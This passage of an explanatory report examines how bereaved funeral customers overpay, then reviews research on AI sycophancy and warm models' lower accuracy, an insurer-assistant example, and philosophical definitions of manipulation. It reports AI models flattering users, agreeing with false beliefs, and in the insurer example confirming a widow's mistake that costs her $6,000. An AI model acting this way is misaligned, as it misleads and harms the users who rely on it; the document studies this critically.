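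Customers rarely switch funeral directors once one has collected the body. In 81% of cases the firm that collected it also arranged the rest of the funeral, and 96% of those customers had never considered switching. Most families already felt committed by the time they met the director to discuss the details. The CMA's *Funerals Market Investigation Summary of Final report* (2020) reports that they typically trust the director to guide them to the most suitable option. One small firm told the CMA that customers had asked it whether to cremate or bury their mother.

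Customers do not ignore price completely. People in a separate set of in-depth interviews said they might have walked away if the quote had been well outside the range they expected. Within that range, hardly anyone negotiated.

### When customers learn the price

The CMA's *Funeral director sales practices and transparency* (2020) reports that about half of a random sample of funeral directors' websites gave no prices, and infers that most customers learned the prices only when they met the director. Of the customers surveyed, 37% had committed themselves, for example by paying a deposit or signing a contract, before they knew the full or likely cost. The National Association of Funeral Directors (NAFD), a British trade body, advised members in a 2013 manual to give costs only after the family had chosen most of the arrangements. The NAFD replied that a director needs to understand what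 the customer wants before giving an estimate, and that a price list should already be on display.

In the same survey, 88% of customers said they had received the right amount of information about options and costs, and 87% said they had received it at the right time. Directors may therefore be right that many families do not want to discuss money early. But someone who has seen only one firm's prices cannot know whether another would have charged less, so these answers are weak evidence that customers got a good deal.

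The CMA also found sales practices that could steer families towards more expensive choices, although it could not tell how often this happened or whether directors intended it. In the clearest example, a regional manager at Co-op, one of the two largest firms, told staff during the pandemic to ask families how many limousines they needed, rather than whether they needed any. The manager also told staff to draw up a full wish list with the family before giving a price, then let the family remove whatever they could not afford. Co-op responded that the manager had briefly departed from its established practices.

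According to the CMA, sales techniques in one of Co-op's regions, including telling customers about extra services, significantly increased sales of those services. This suggests that how an adviser structures a conversation can change what bereaved people buy, even if everything the adviser tells them is true. However, this was not a controlled experiment, so it doesn't reliably show how much the wording mattered.

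### The estimated overpayment

The regulator estimated that customers across a significant part of the market had overpaid by at least £400 per funeral, on average, between 2014 and 2018. It did not do this by comparing grieving customers with calmer ones. It calculated how much profit firms made beyond a reasonable return on the money invested in them:

overpayment per funeral = (profit − capital × reasonable rate of return) ÷ number of funerals.

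Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm has £5 million of capital and that a reasonable return is 8% a year, or £400,000. If it earns £800,000 from 1,000 funerals that year, the excess is £400,000, or £400 per funeral.

The CMA made this kind of calculation for 13 large firms, which ran 42% of the country's branches, and got an average of more than £400. It then judged that some smaller firms were probably making similar profits. The NAFD (2020) objected that this wrongly applied data from a few big companies to small ones. The objection is a good reason not to assume that every family overpaid by £400, which the CMA itself warns against, but it does not affect the estimate for the large firms.

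The estimate could also be too low, because it mostly takes firms' costs as given. If a badly run firm spends £300 more than necessary on each funeral and passes this on to its customers, they pay too much but the firm makes no excess profit. On the other hand, the estimated overpayment at the large firms fell towards the end of the period.

The £400 figure measures the effect of weak competition, which has several causes, so it does not isolate the effect of grief. Customers also overpaid for cremations, by an estimated £80 to £210 on average, depending on who ran the crematorium and how the land was valued. Planning rules and high building costs make it hard to open a competing crematorium, regardless of customers' state of mind.

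### Grief, haste, inexperience and duty

The CMA attributes customers' behaviour to the emotional effects of bereavement, together with lack of time, competing demands, inexperience, social pressure and the wish to do right by the dead. It does not estimate how much each factor contributes, but some of its evidence helps to separate their effects.

Haste is the easiest factor to observe. Hospices and care homes often have nowhere to keep a body, and one hospice told a woman that her husband's body had to be gone by 5pm that day. If haste were the main problem, families with more time should compare more firms. A coroner's investigation gives some families extra time, but the survey found no sign that they were more likely to compare or switch. This test is rough, because the survey included only 32 such people and deaths that go to a coroner are more often sudden or traumatic. Some people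 also compare firms when time is short. Of the 48 people in the survey who had compared firms, 22 said that a funeral director had collected the body within 24 hours.

Inexperience probably matters a great deal. Just over half of the people surveyed were arranging their first such funeral, and those interviewed in depth showed little awareness that prices could vary much between firms. Someone who doesn't know this has little reason to shop around, grieving or not. Experience doesn't necessarily help, since many people return to the firm they used last time. Rugg and Jones, whose 2019 study the CMA discusses, warned against presuming that funeral customers are gullible, because people carry what they learn from one funeral to the next. But their participants had volunteered for the study and may have been unusually confident.

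Families also have to guess what the dead person wanted. In a survey by the insurer SunLife, 58% of those who had arranged a funeral knew whether the person wanted burial or cremation, but only 13% knew what type of coffin they wanted. Fewer than 1% knew all the preferences the survey listed. Uncertainty seems to lead people to choose the more expensive option. They were more willing to leave something out, such as a car for the family, if they felt the dead person would have approved. This looks like a considered judgement about someone else's wishes rather than an inability to decide.

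The evidence on grief itself is thinner. A literature review by the research organisation NatCen for the regulator reported a consensus that grief makes informed decisions difficult. However, few of the studies were about funerals, so the review also drew on research into organ donation, miscarriage and the choice of welfare services. One customer whose father had just died could not remember how to start the car. But Kate Woodthorpe, who studies funerals, told the CMA that the person who deals with the funeral director is often the clearest thinker in the family, not the one suffering most.

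The regulator concluded that haste, inexperience and the other pressures are likely to affect even customers unimpaired by grief. This is consistent with the small differences psychologists have found in bereaved people's attention and speed. Many funeral customers can make poor purchases even if most of them are able to think.

### Paying more out of love

Perhaps families who spend more are getting what they want. Many interviewees saw a good send-off as a last duty of care. They thought haggling would make them look like a "cheapskate" and reflect badly on their relationship with the dead person. A daughter who chooses an oak coffin because she thinks her mother deserved it has not made a mistake, and a regulator would be wrong to count her choice as harm.

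This is a good objection to treating expensive funerals as a symptom of impairment, but it does not explain the £400. That figure is only the profit above a reasonable return, after subtracting the firm's costs, including the cost of a better coffin. The CMA found that neither costs nor differences in quality could account for the persistent excess. It also found that the two largest firms, Dignity and Co-op, quoted fees that were on average about £1,400 and £800 higher than those of other directors. Few customers compared prices, so most would not have known they were paying a premium and could hardly have meant it as an expression of love.

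Love may, however, help explain why the overpayment lasts. If asking for a discount feels like an insult to the dead, even customers who are thinking clearly can pay too much, because directors face less pressure to lower their prices.

The assistant's fourth reply in the insurer example appeals to the same feeling by telling the widow that leaving the money with the insurer would honour her husband. A family that pays for a better coffin gets the coffin, but the widow would give up $6,000 in the first year and get nothing for her husband in return, unless he had wanted her to keep the money there.

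### The 2021 order and its results

The CMA seriously considered controlling prices, but the pandemic made it impractical to design the controls, so it chose to make prices easier to see instead. Its *Funerals market study* page dates the resulting legal order to 16 June 2021. Funeral directors must now display a standard price list in their branches and on their websites, including a headline price for a specified set of services that make up a basic funeral with mourners present. They must also disclose who ultimately owns the business, and they may not pay hospitals, hospices or care homes to send them customers. The CMA had warned that measures to improve competition were unlikely to be enough, because bereaved customers would still find it hard to engage with prices.

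The CMA's *Funerals sector Annual review of market outcomes* (August 2025) largely supports this. It reports no evidence that the order had significantly increased shopping around or directly reduced prices. Among firms with five or more branches, average revenue per funeral rose more slowly than inflation between September 2021 and August 2024. But cheaper funerals without mourners had become more popular, and the pandemic may have accustomed people to simpler ones. The CMA thought the order might be restraining prices to some extent, but could not separate its effect from those of other changes.

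The evidence on shopping around is also hard to interpret. In SunLife's annual surveys from 2017 to 2022, between 17% and 20% of people who had arranged a funeral said they had obtained quotes from at least two directors. The figure was 40% in 2023 and 35% in 2024, but in those years SunLife asked instead whether people had compared prices. Someone can compare two published price lists without requesting a quote, so the old question might have missed the behaviour that the order was meant to encourage. The new question has no earlier results. The order may therefore have had a modest effect that these surveys could not detect, although most customers still do not compare prices.

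The CMA did see other benefits. People can more easily compare directors if they want to and choose a funeral that fits their budget, and they are less likely to be surprised by the final bill. In SunLife's 2024 survey, 87% of those who had compared prices said it was quite or very easy. The CMA considered the cost to firms modest, but decided against further transparency rules because it did not expect them to improve competition. It also decided against price controls, partly because price rises had slowed and partly because it feared that firms would save money on the care of the body, which customers cannot see, or promote packages that the controls did not cover.

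### From funeral directors to AI assistants

The CMA states that its findings "do not rely upon questioning the motives of individual funeral directors", many of whom believe they are acting in their customers' best interests. The problem can arise whenever customers trust a single adviser, do not look elsewhere and learn the price late. The same could happen with an insurer's assistant, even if nobody at the company wants to mislead the widow. The insurer already has her money and keeps it if she does nothing, so she is in a similar position to a family whose funeral director already has the body.

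The great majority of funeral customers were satisfied with the information they received, even though many of them overpaid. An insurer therefore cannot show that its assistant treats bereaved people fairly just by reporting that they liked the conversation.

In other ways the widow is better placed than a funeral customer. She has no 5pm deadline, and she can still move the money later, whereas a family cannot hold the funeral again. A funeral director also does skilled physical work that most families could not do themselves, but the widow mainly needs a few facts, which the second reply provides.

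A company's instructions could spread further through an AI assistant than through a funeral firm's staff. The Co-op manager relied on staff in one region, some of whom might have ignored the advice about limousines. An insurer can put a similar instruction in a system prompt and apply it to every conversation at once. The insurer can correct a bad instruction just as quickly, and an auditor with access to the prompt could read the instruction.

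The investigation produced much less evidence about tone. A local advice charity told the CMA that bereaved people are particularly vulnerable to "being reassured by a kindly confident salesperson", which is plausible, but the regulator did not test whether kind directors sell more than brusque ones. The results of the 2021 order also do not show how well an assistant could inform people, because a price list helps only those who look at it and then find another to compare it with, whereas an assistant can include both interest rates in its answer to a widow who never thought to ask.

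## Sycophancy and the accuracy of warmer models

An assistant that could give the widow both interest rates will not help her if it agrees with what she already believes. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can arise without the company intending it. In a large experiment published in 2026, models that researchers had trained to sound warmer agreed with false beliefs more often.

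### Kindness, tact and plain error

A kind reply takes account of how the user feels, and a tactful one also delivers bad news at a considerate time and in considerate words. Neither has to leave the user believing something false. A reply becomes sycophantic when concern for the user's feelings or opinions changes its substance, for example when it leaves out a correction or praises a plan that deserves a warning.

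Sycophancy is harder to tell apart from plain error, because the wrong answer can look the same. A model that calls London the capital of France no matter who asks is simply wrong. If it answers "Paris" to a neutral question but "London" to a user who adds "I think the answer is London", it is sycophantic. Researchers can therefore measure sycophancy by asking the same questions twice:

sycophancy = error rate when users state a false belief − error rate when they do not.

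Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong when users ask neutrally, and 32 wrong when they suggest a false answer. Sycophancy accounts for 12 of the 32 errors, and the other 20 would have happened anyway. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used this kind of comparison in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. The distinction matters because gaps in knowledge and sycophancy need different remedies. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates of sycophancy can fail for different reasons. A Llama model's failures came mainly from gaps in knowledge, and a Qwen model's mainly from true sycophancy.

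Personal advice rarely has a correct answer to check against. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term "social sycophancy" for affirming users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

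One way to detect social sycophancy is to compare a model's reply to a person with its separate judgement of that person's behaviour. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) made this comparison for seven models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When models independently judged a poster to be in the wrong, they often left that judgement out of their reply to the poster.

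Studies define sycophancy differently enough that their rates are not comparable. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites an expert survey whose title calls AI sycophancy "a fragmented construct".

### How models learn to agree

Part of the explanation may be the human writing that models learn from. People often soften hard truths or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm language and agreement tend to occur together. Ibrahim and colleagues predicted that training a model to use warmer language would also make it agree more.

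*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts a similar idea in geometric terms. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can look for directions among them that correspond to traits such as warmth or compliance with harmful requests. If the angle between those two directions is θ, then pushing the model towards warmth also moves it towards compliance:

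change in compliance = change in warmth × cos θ.

When the directions for warmth and compliance are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and extra warmth adds no compliance. At 60 degrees, cos θ is 0.5, so each unit of warmth adds half a unit of compliance. This picture is simplified, and complying with a harmful request differs from agreeing with a false belief, but the picture may help explain why narrow training can change a model broadly.

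The other suspected cause is training on approval. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The score usually combines several signals. In a simplified version with two,

score = a × accuracy + b × approval,

where a and b are the weights the developer gives to each signal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correction gets 1 for accuracy and 0.6 for approval, while a pleasant falsehood gets 0 and 0.9. The falsehood scores higher only if b is more than 3.3 times a. But if the accuracy check misses most of the problem and gives the falsehood 0.8, it scores higher as soon as b is more than two-thirds of a. The developer can value accuracy more than approval and still train the model to flatter.

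In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

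Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data, so the episode is good evidence that users' approval can hide sycophancy but weaker evidence that training on approval caused it.

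Research on Claude points to the same weakness in user ratings. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million conversations and found that, in rare cases, the AI undermined users' ability to make decisions. These users at first rated those conversations positively.

Researchers still disagree about how much preference data, the records of which responses people or other models liked better, contributes to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats such data as one possible source and recounts an early finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the usual explanation and measures sycophancy at successive stages of training. Approval ratings cannot fully explain sycophancy, because the Nature study made models more sycophantic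 without using any.

### Five models and 3,667 rewritten replies

Ibrahim and colleagues selected 1,617 real conversations, containing 3,667 replies, from a public collection donated by ChatGPT users. The sample had equal shares of factual, creative, technical, advice, refusal and other conversations. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had done so.

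They fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies, which gave them an original and a warm version of each. They scored warmth with a program that calculates how much more likely a text would be after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Scores rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the models from that point.

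Human raters also found the new versions warmer. Their ratings are important because the automatic score can be misleading. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) found that the score matched people's judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic only 31% of the time.

Both versions of each model then answered questions from four tests, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers drew 500 questions from each test except the one on conspiracy theories, which has only 125. GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

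The researchers also repeated the questions with added sentences that expressed sadness, anger or happiness, described the user's relationship with the model, or indicated how much was at stake. They tested each version with and without a false belief stated by the user. In one example, a user says they feel down about everything, asks whether the Earth is flat, and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

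On the unaltered questions, the original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the test. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjustment for differences between models and tests, the average increase was 7.43 points. The gap between the two versions changed with what else the user wrote:

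| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| Admiration for or deference to the model | 5.24 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| Any of the three emotions | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any single emotion or circumstance. When users expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 percentage points higher than the original models'. If 10,000 sad users each asked a question, the warm models would give 1,190 more wrong answers than the originals, compared with 743 more if the users did not express sadness. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly.

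Much of the loss in accuracy was not sycophancy in the strict sense, because it appeared even when the user had given the model nothing to agree with. In the analysis that produced the 12.1-point figure, the gap was already 6.8 points on questions with no belief or emotion attached. In an example from *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user asks neutrally whether the Moon landings were real, and the warm model answers that there are lots of differing opinions. According to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026), a warm model asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack might reply that it is fascinating how coughing can sometimes provide relief. A grieving customer with no mistaken belief could still get a vague or wrong answer from such a model.

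### Why the abstract gives a larger figure

The abstract of the Nature study reports error rates "+10 to +30 percentage points" higher in warm models, but the paper does not derive this range. The range probably describes particular models under harder conditions. It cannot describe the average effect on plain questions, because error rates rose by less than 9 points on all four tests. Instructing Qwen-32b to be warm lowered its accuracy by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs. Fine-tuning generally had a larger effect than instructions, so losses above 14 points are plausible in some cases.

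The university's press release adds to the confusion by reporting "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 17.43%, the increase is 7.43 percentage points, but the model makes 74% more mistakes. The average relative increase in the study was 60.3%, well above the press release's range. The figures with a clear derivation are 7.43 percentage points for plain questions and 11.9 for questions from sad users.

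### Whether warmth caused the errors

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' errors. These models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A general loss of ability therefore does not explain most of the errors.

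The length of the answers does not explain the increase in errors either. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and original ones 877, and longer replies tended to be more accurate, by 0.32 points per 100 characters. That difference in length would account for about 0.46 points. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found an increase in errors of 6.99 points.

In the most informative check, the researchers rewrote the same conversations in a cold style and trained three of the models on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. If training on these conversations were harmful in itself, the cold models should have made more errors too. However, the cold style was also more direct and concise, and directness might improve accuracy enough to hide some harm from the training.

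Shi and colleagues argue that the training conversations themselves, rather than their warm tone, were the main problem. They added a control that the Nature study lacked by training models on the donated conversations without changing the tone. These models often lost as much accuracy as the warm ones, or more. On the test of common falsehoods, a Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. A DeepSeek model's general knowledge score fell from 49% to 35% after training on the unaltered replies, but only to 44% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to a mismatch between the long, varied training chats and the short, factual test questions.

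In a second experiment, they trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions more closely. This time, training on uniformly warm replies did not change the Llama model's scores for general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine. This is strong evidence that a warm tone does not inevitably make a model less accurate.

The same experiment gives some reason for concern about warmth. One test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it expresses when questioned neutrally. After uniformly warm training, scores on this test fell for all three models, from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. All three scored higher when the training instead matched the tone to the task, such as firm for a false claim and warm for emotional support. This suggests that the choice of when to be warm matters. However, the experiment included no version without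 a set tone, so warmth may not have caused the whole fall.

The two studies may disagree less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, with 7 to 8 billion weights, on nearly ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, and the one model that lost general knowledge was their smallest. Fine-tuning on chat logs may harm small models whatever the tone, while warmth may do additional harm in larger ones. Testing this would require training large models on the unaltered replies, which neither study did. For now, the 7.43 points are better evidence that a common way of making models warmer can reduce their accuracy than that warmth always reduces it by a fixed amount.

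Setting the tone with a system prompt had smaller and less consistent effects in the Nature study. Shi and colleagues also found mixed effects. A prompt asking for warmth throughout lowered GPT-4o-mini's general-knowledge score from 73% to 62% but raised a Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the detailed prompt also helped it reason. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional matters and direct about factual ones gave the best general-knowledge score of any prompt they tried.

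### Flattering advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues, writing in Science, measured how often 11 models affirmed users' actions and then tested how sycophancy affected 2,405 participants. Factual quizzes cannot measure these effects.

For the first part, the researchers used general requests for advice, descriptions of harmful actions, and 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the Reddit posters in 51% of cases. The Decoder quotes GPT-4o's reply to someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The top-voted human reply said that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home.

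The study's best-known result, that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do, appears to be a difference in percentage points, although Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* presents it as "49 percent more likely than a human". On general advice, Cheng and colleagues label the models' 48% as a difference from a human rate of 39%, which would put the models at about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would put them at only 58%. The 49% also matches the average of the results for the three sets of queries (48, 51 and 47), which cannot all be relative increases because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

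In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict in their lives and discussed it over eight turns with an AI model that was set either to affirm them or not to. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the affirming model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imagined conflicts. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the non-affirming model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the affirming one.

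Participants rated the flattering AI's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. A company that judges its assistant by satisfaction scores could therefore reward flattery.

One of the experiments with imagined conflicts tested tone and agreement separately. Participants read either affirming or critical replies, written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Agreement changed how participants judged the conflict, but style had no significant effect. A friendly correction was no worse for people's judgement than a neutral one, and making a sycophantic assistant sound more neutral is unlikely to solve the problem.

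Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. They found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. Some of the measured difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than from flattery making them less willing. The participants were also Americans in conflict with someone they knew, not bereaved people with money to invest.

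### Evidence from newer models

All five models in the Nature study date from 2024. The questions had definite answers, none concerned a beneficiary's finances, and the sadness was a short statement attached to a quiz question. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that this design could overstate the danger if real users rarely combine personal disclosures with factual questions. It could also understate the danger, because companion and counselling apps may train their models on much more emotional conversations.

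The Russian news report *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford project that retested 50 known behaviours on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in the newer models, but sycophancy was one of three that had become stronger.

Some models have become much less sycophantic. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal assistants that keep a memory of their users. GPT-6 Sol's sycophancy scores ranged from 11 to 20 across the tests, compared with 55 to 88 for the earlier GPT-5.5 and 60 to 93 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

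*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on longer conversations and marked them down for both sycophancy and coldness. With an ordinary system prompt, sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A prompt that put accuracy first cut the rate from 27% to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and from 64% to 7% for Gemini, but it also made replies colder. Coldness failures rose from 1% to 16% for GPT-6 Astra, from 2% to 13% for Claude Fable 5.1 and from 6% to 42% for Gemini. An insurer could therefore make its assistant much more truthful with a short instruction, but it would have to check that the assistant did not become curt with a widow.

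The rate was lower in real conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Personal finance, the subject of about one in nine conversations, was not one of these high-rate topics. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9% when they did not, so a customer who insists on a false belief may be more likely to get agreement than one who mentions it once.

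Anthropic assessed its own product using another Claude model, so the rates depend on that model's judgement. The rates also come from users of a general assistant, most of whom were probably not in acute distress.

The effect of users' emotions is still uncertain. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how six commercial models responded to people who wanted approval for premature decisions. Claude Opus became more cautious when the user was distressed, but the other five did not. In one case, Opus praised the user's energy, declined to just say "good choice", and asked whether the decision came from wanting to go somewhere or wanting to escape.

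Shi and colleagues found that emotional sentences slightly reduced sycophancy in the small models they tested, contrary to what the Nature study would suggest. But the sentences also lowered one Llama model's accuracy on medical reasoning from 43% to 29%, partly because the model sometimes referred users to crisis services instead of answering the question. An assistant could similarly respond to a customer's grief and ignore their question about money.

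### Training for warmth and accuracy together

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports a training method that made all four models tested warmer and safer, though their general knowledge scores fell modestly. In three of the four, the method left the directions for warmth and compliance less aligned than ordinary warmth training did, which fits the geometric explanation. In the fourth, it left them slightly more aligned.

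Training aimed at sycophancy also looks promising. Anthropic identified how people pushed back in conversations about relationships and built artificial training examples from these patterns. It then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects. Many things change between two versions of a model, so Anthropic does not credit the new examples with the whole improvement.

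Adjusting tone alone achieves less. When Shi and colleagues trained a Llama model to vary its tone by task, the share of opinion questions on which it did not simply side with the user rose from 3.7% to 9.6%. That was the largest improvement among their training methods, but the model still sided with users about nine times in ten. A company that wants an assistant to correct people has to train or instruct it to do so rather than rely on a firmer tone.

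### The widow's two warm replies

The assistant's second reply in the insurer example is warm without being sycophantic, because it keeps every fact from the plain version and corrects the widow's mistake. The correction causes her no distress that a considerate person would want to spare her.

The third reply confirms a false belief with "Yes, you've understood it correctly" and discourages her from checking with "one thing you needn't worry about". If she leaves the money in the account for a year as a result, she loses $6,000. The condolence in the same reply is harmless, and removing it would not correct the error.

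The insurer could test whether the third reply is sycophancy by asking its assistant neutrally whether beneficiaries must keep their money in the account. If the assistant answers no, it can give the right answer, and the widow's belief changed the reply. If it answers yes, the cause is more likely to be plain error, or manipulation if the insurer instructed the assistant to mislead people.

A sycophantic reply can serve the insurer in this case because the widow's mistake happens to favour it. She keeps her money in its account, and she may like the assistant better for agreeing with her. But a sycophantic assistant agrees with what the customer believes even when that hurts the company. Another widow might believe that she has to withdraw everything within 30 days. If the assistant agreed with her, the insurer would lose a deposit it could have kept by telling her the truth.

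Other mistakes could have worse consequences. If a customer wrongly believes that the policy pays double for an accidental death and the assistant agrees, the insurer has to disappoint a grieving person who has its confirmation in writing and may already have spent money because of it. The assistant might also agree with a customer who wrongly suspects the insurer of cheating, as the 2025 version of GPT-4o did when it fuelled users' anger. The insurer then has to deal with complaints that its own assistant encouraged.

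This gives an insurer a commercial reason to reduce sycophancy, but not necessarily to remove every error, since it could correct the mistakes that cost it money and leave the profitable ones. An assistant that agrees with both kinds of false belief is probably sycophantic. But sycophancy doesn't fully explain an assistant that reliably corrects the widow who thinks she must withdraw the money and not the one who thinks she must leave it.

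## What counts as manipulation by tone

An assistant that corrects only the mistakes that cost the insurer money looks more like a manipulator than a flatterer. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement. This definition is precise enough to cover a salesperson who frightens customers with invented dangers, but it doesn't settle whether a condolence can be manipulative, or whether a company can manipulate people with wording that none of its employees chose.

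Experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that listeners can examine and accept. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Whether a warm sentence counts as manipulation depends on which of the main definitions is used.

### Hidden influence

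*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. The weaknesses include biases most people share and personal circumstances such as fear or money trouble.

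The argument for this definition is that people can deal with influences they notice. Someone who knows that a friend is trying to persuade them can weigh the friend's reasons or ignore them. Even the victim of a threat knows they are being pressured. A hidden influence takes away the chance to respond knowingly. Lying is one way to hide an influence, but a manipulator can also stir up guilt or temptation without the person noticing.

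Guilt trips are also the usual counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells a case by the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father thinks the city is too dangerous and keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice feels guilty and cancels. She may understand what her father is doing, yet he still seems to have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like him try to hide their strategy and fail, and so have only attempted manipulation. Klenk objects that whether someone manipulates shouldn't depend on whether the victim happens to notice. Defining manipulation as hidden also encourages regulators to train victims to be more alert instead of restraining manipulators.

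Perhaps only the manipulator's intentions need to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes several accounts of this kind. They fit a condolence used as a sales technique, but not a teenager's nagging for a phone, because the teenager's intentions are obvious. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which classifies emotional manipulation by language models, distinguishes a stated intent to help from a hidden intent to sell more. It treats hidden intent as one possible sign of manipulation, not a requirement.

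### Faulty beliefs and feelings

In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if a person dwells on something that matters little to the choice. This explains why lies and guilt trips both count as manipulation. A liar produces a false belief, and a guilt-tripper produces guilt that the person has no good reason to feel.

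Philosophers disagree about whether manipulators must themselves regard the state of mind they are trying to induce as faulty. Noggle held in 1996 that they must. On other views, the state of mind has to be faulty in fact. Suppose an insurer sincerely but wrongly believes that its account is the best place for a widow's money. Its sales pitch would be manipulation only on the second kind of view.

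Nagging is a problem for this definition too. A parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Noggle tried to solve this in 2025 by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The parent's mistake is to act against their better judgement. It isn't clear that all pressure works this way, since giving in can be a sensible way to end the nagging.

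### Indifference to good reasons

Klenk's definition concerns how the influencer chose the method. Someone acts manipulatively if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by using a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons there may be for doing so.

A salesperson who tells a customer how envious their colleagues will be, for instance, has chosen that line because it sells cars, even if the car is a good buy. If the line also revealed a good reason to buy, that would be a side effect. The definition covers open guilt trips, nagging and lies, and the victim doesn't need to be fooled.

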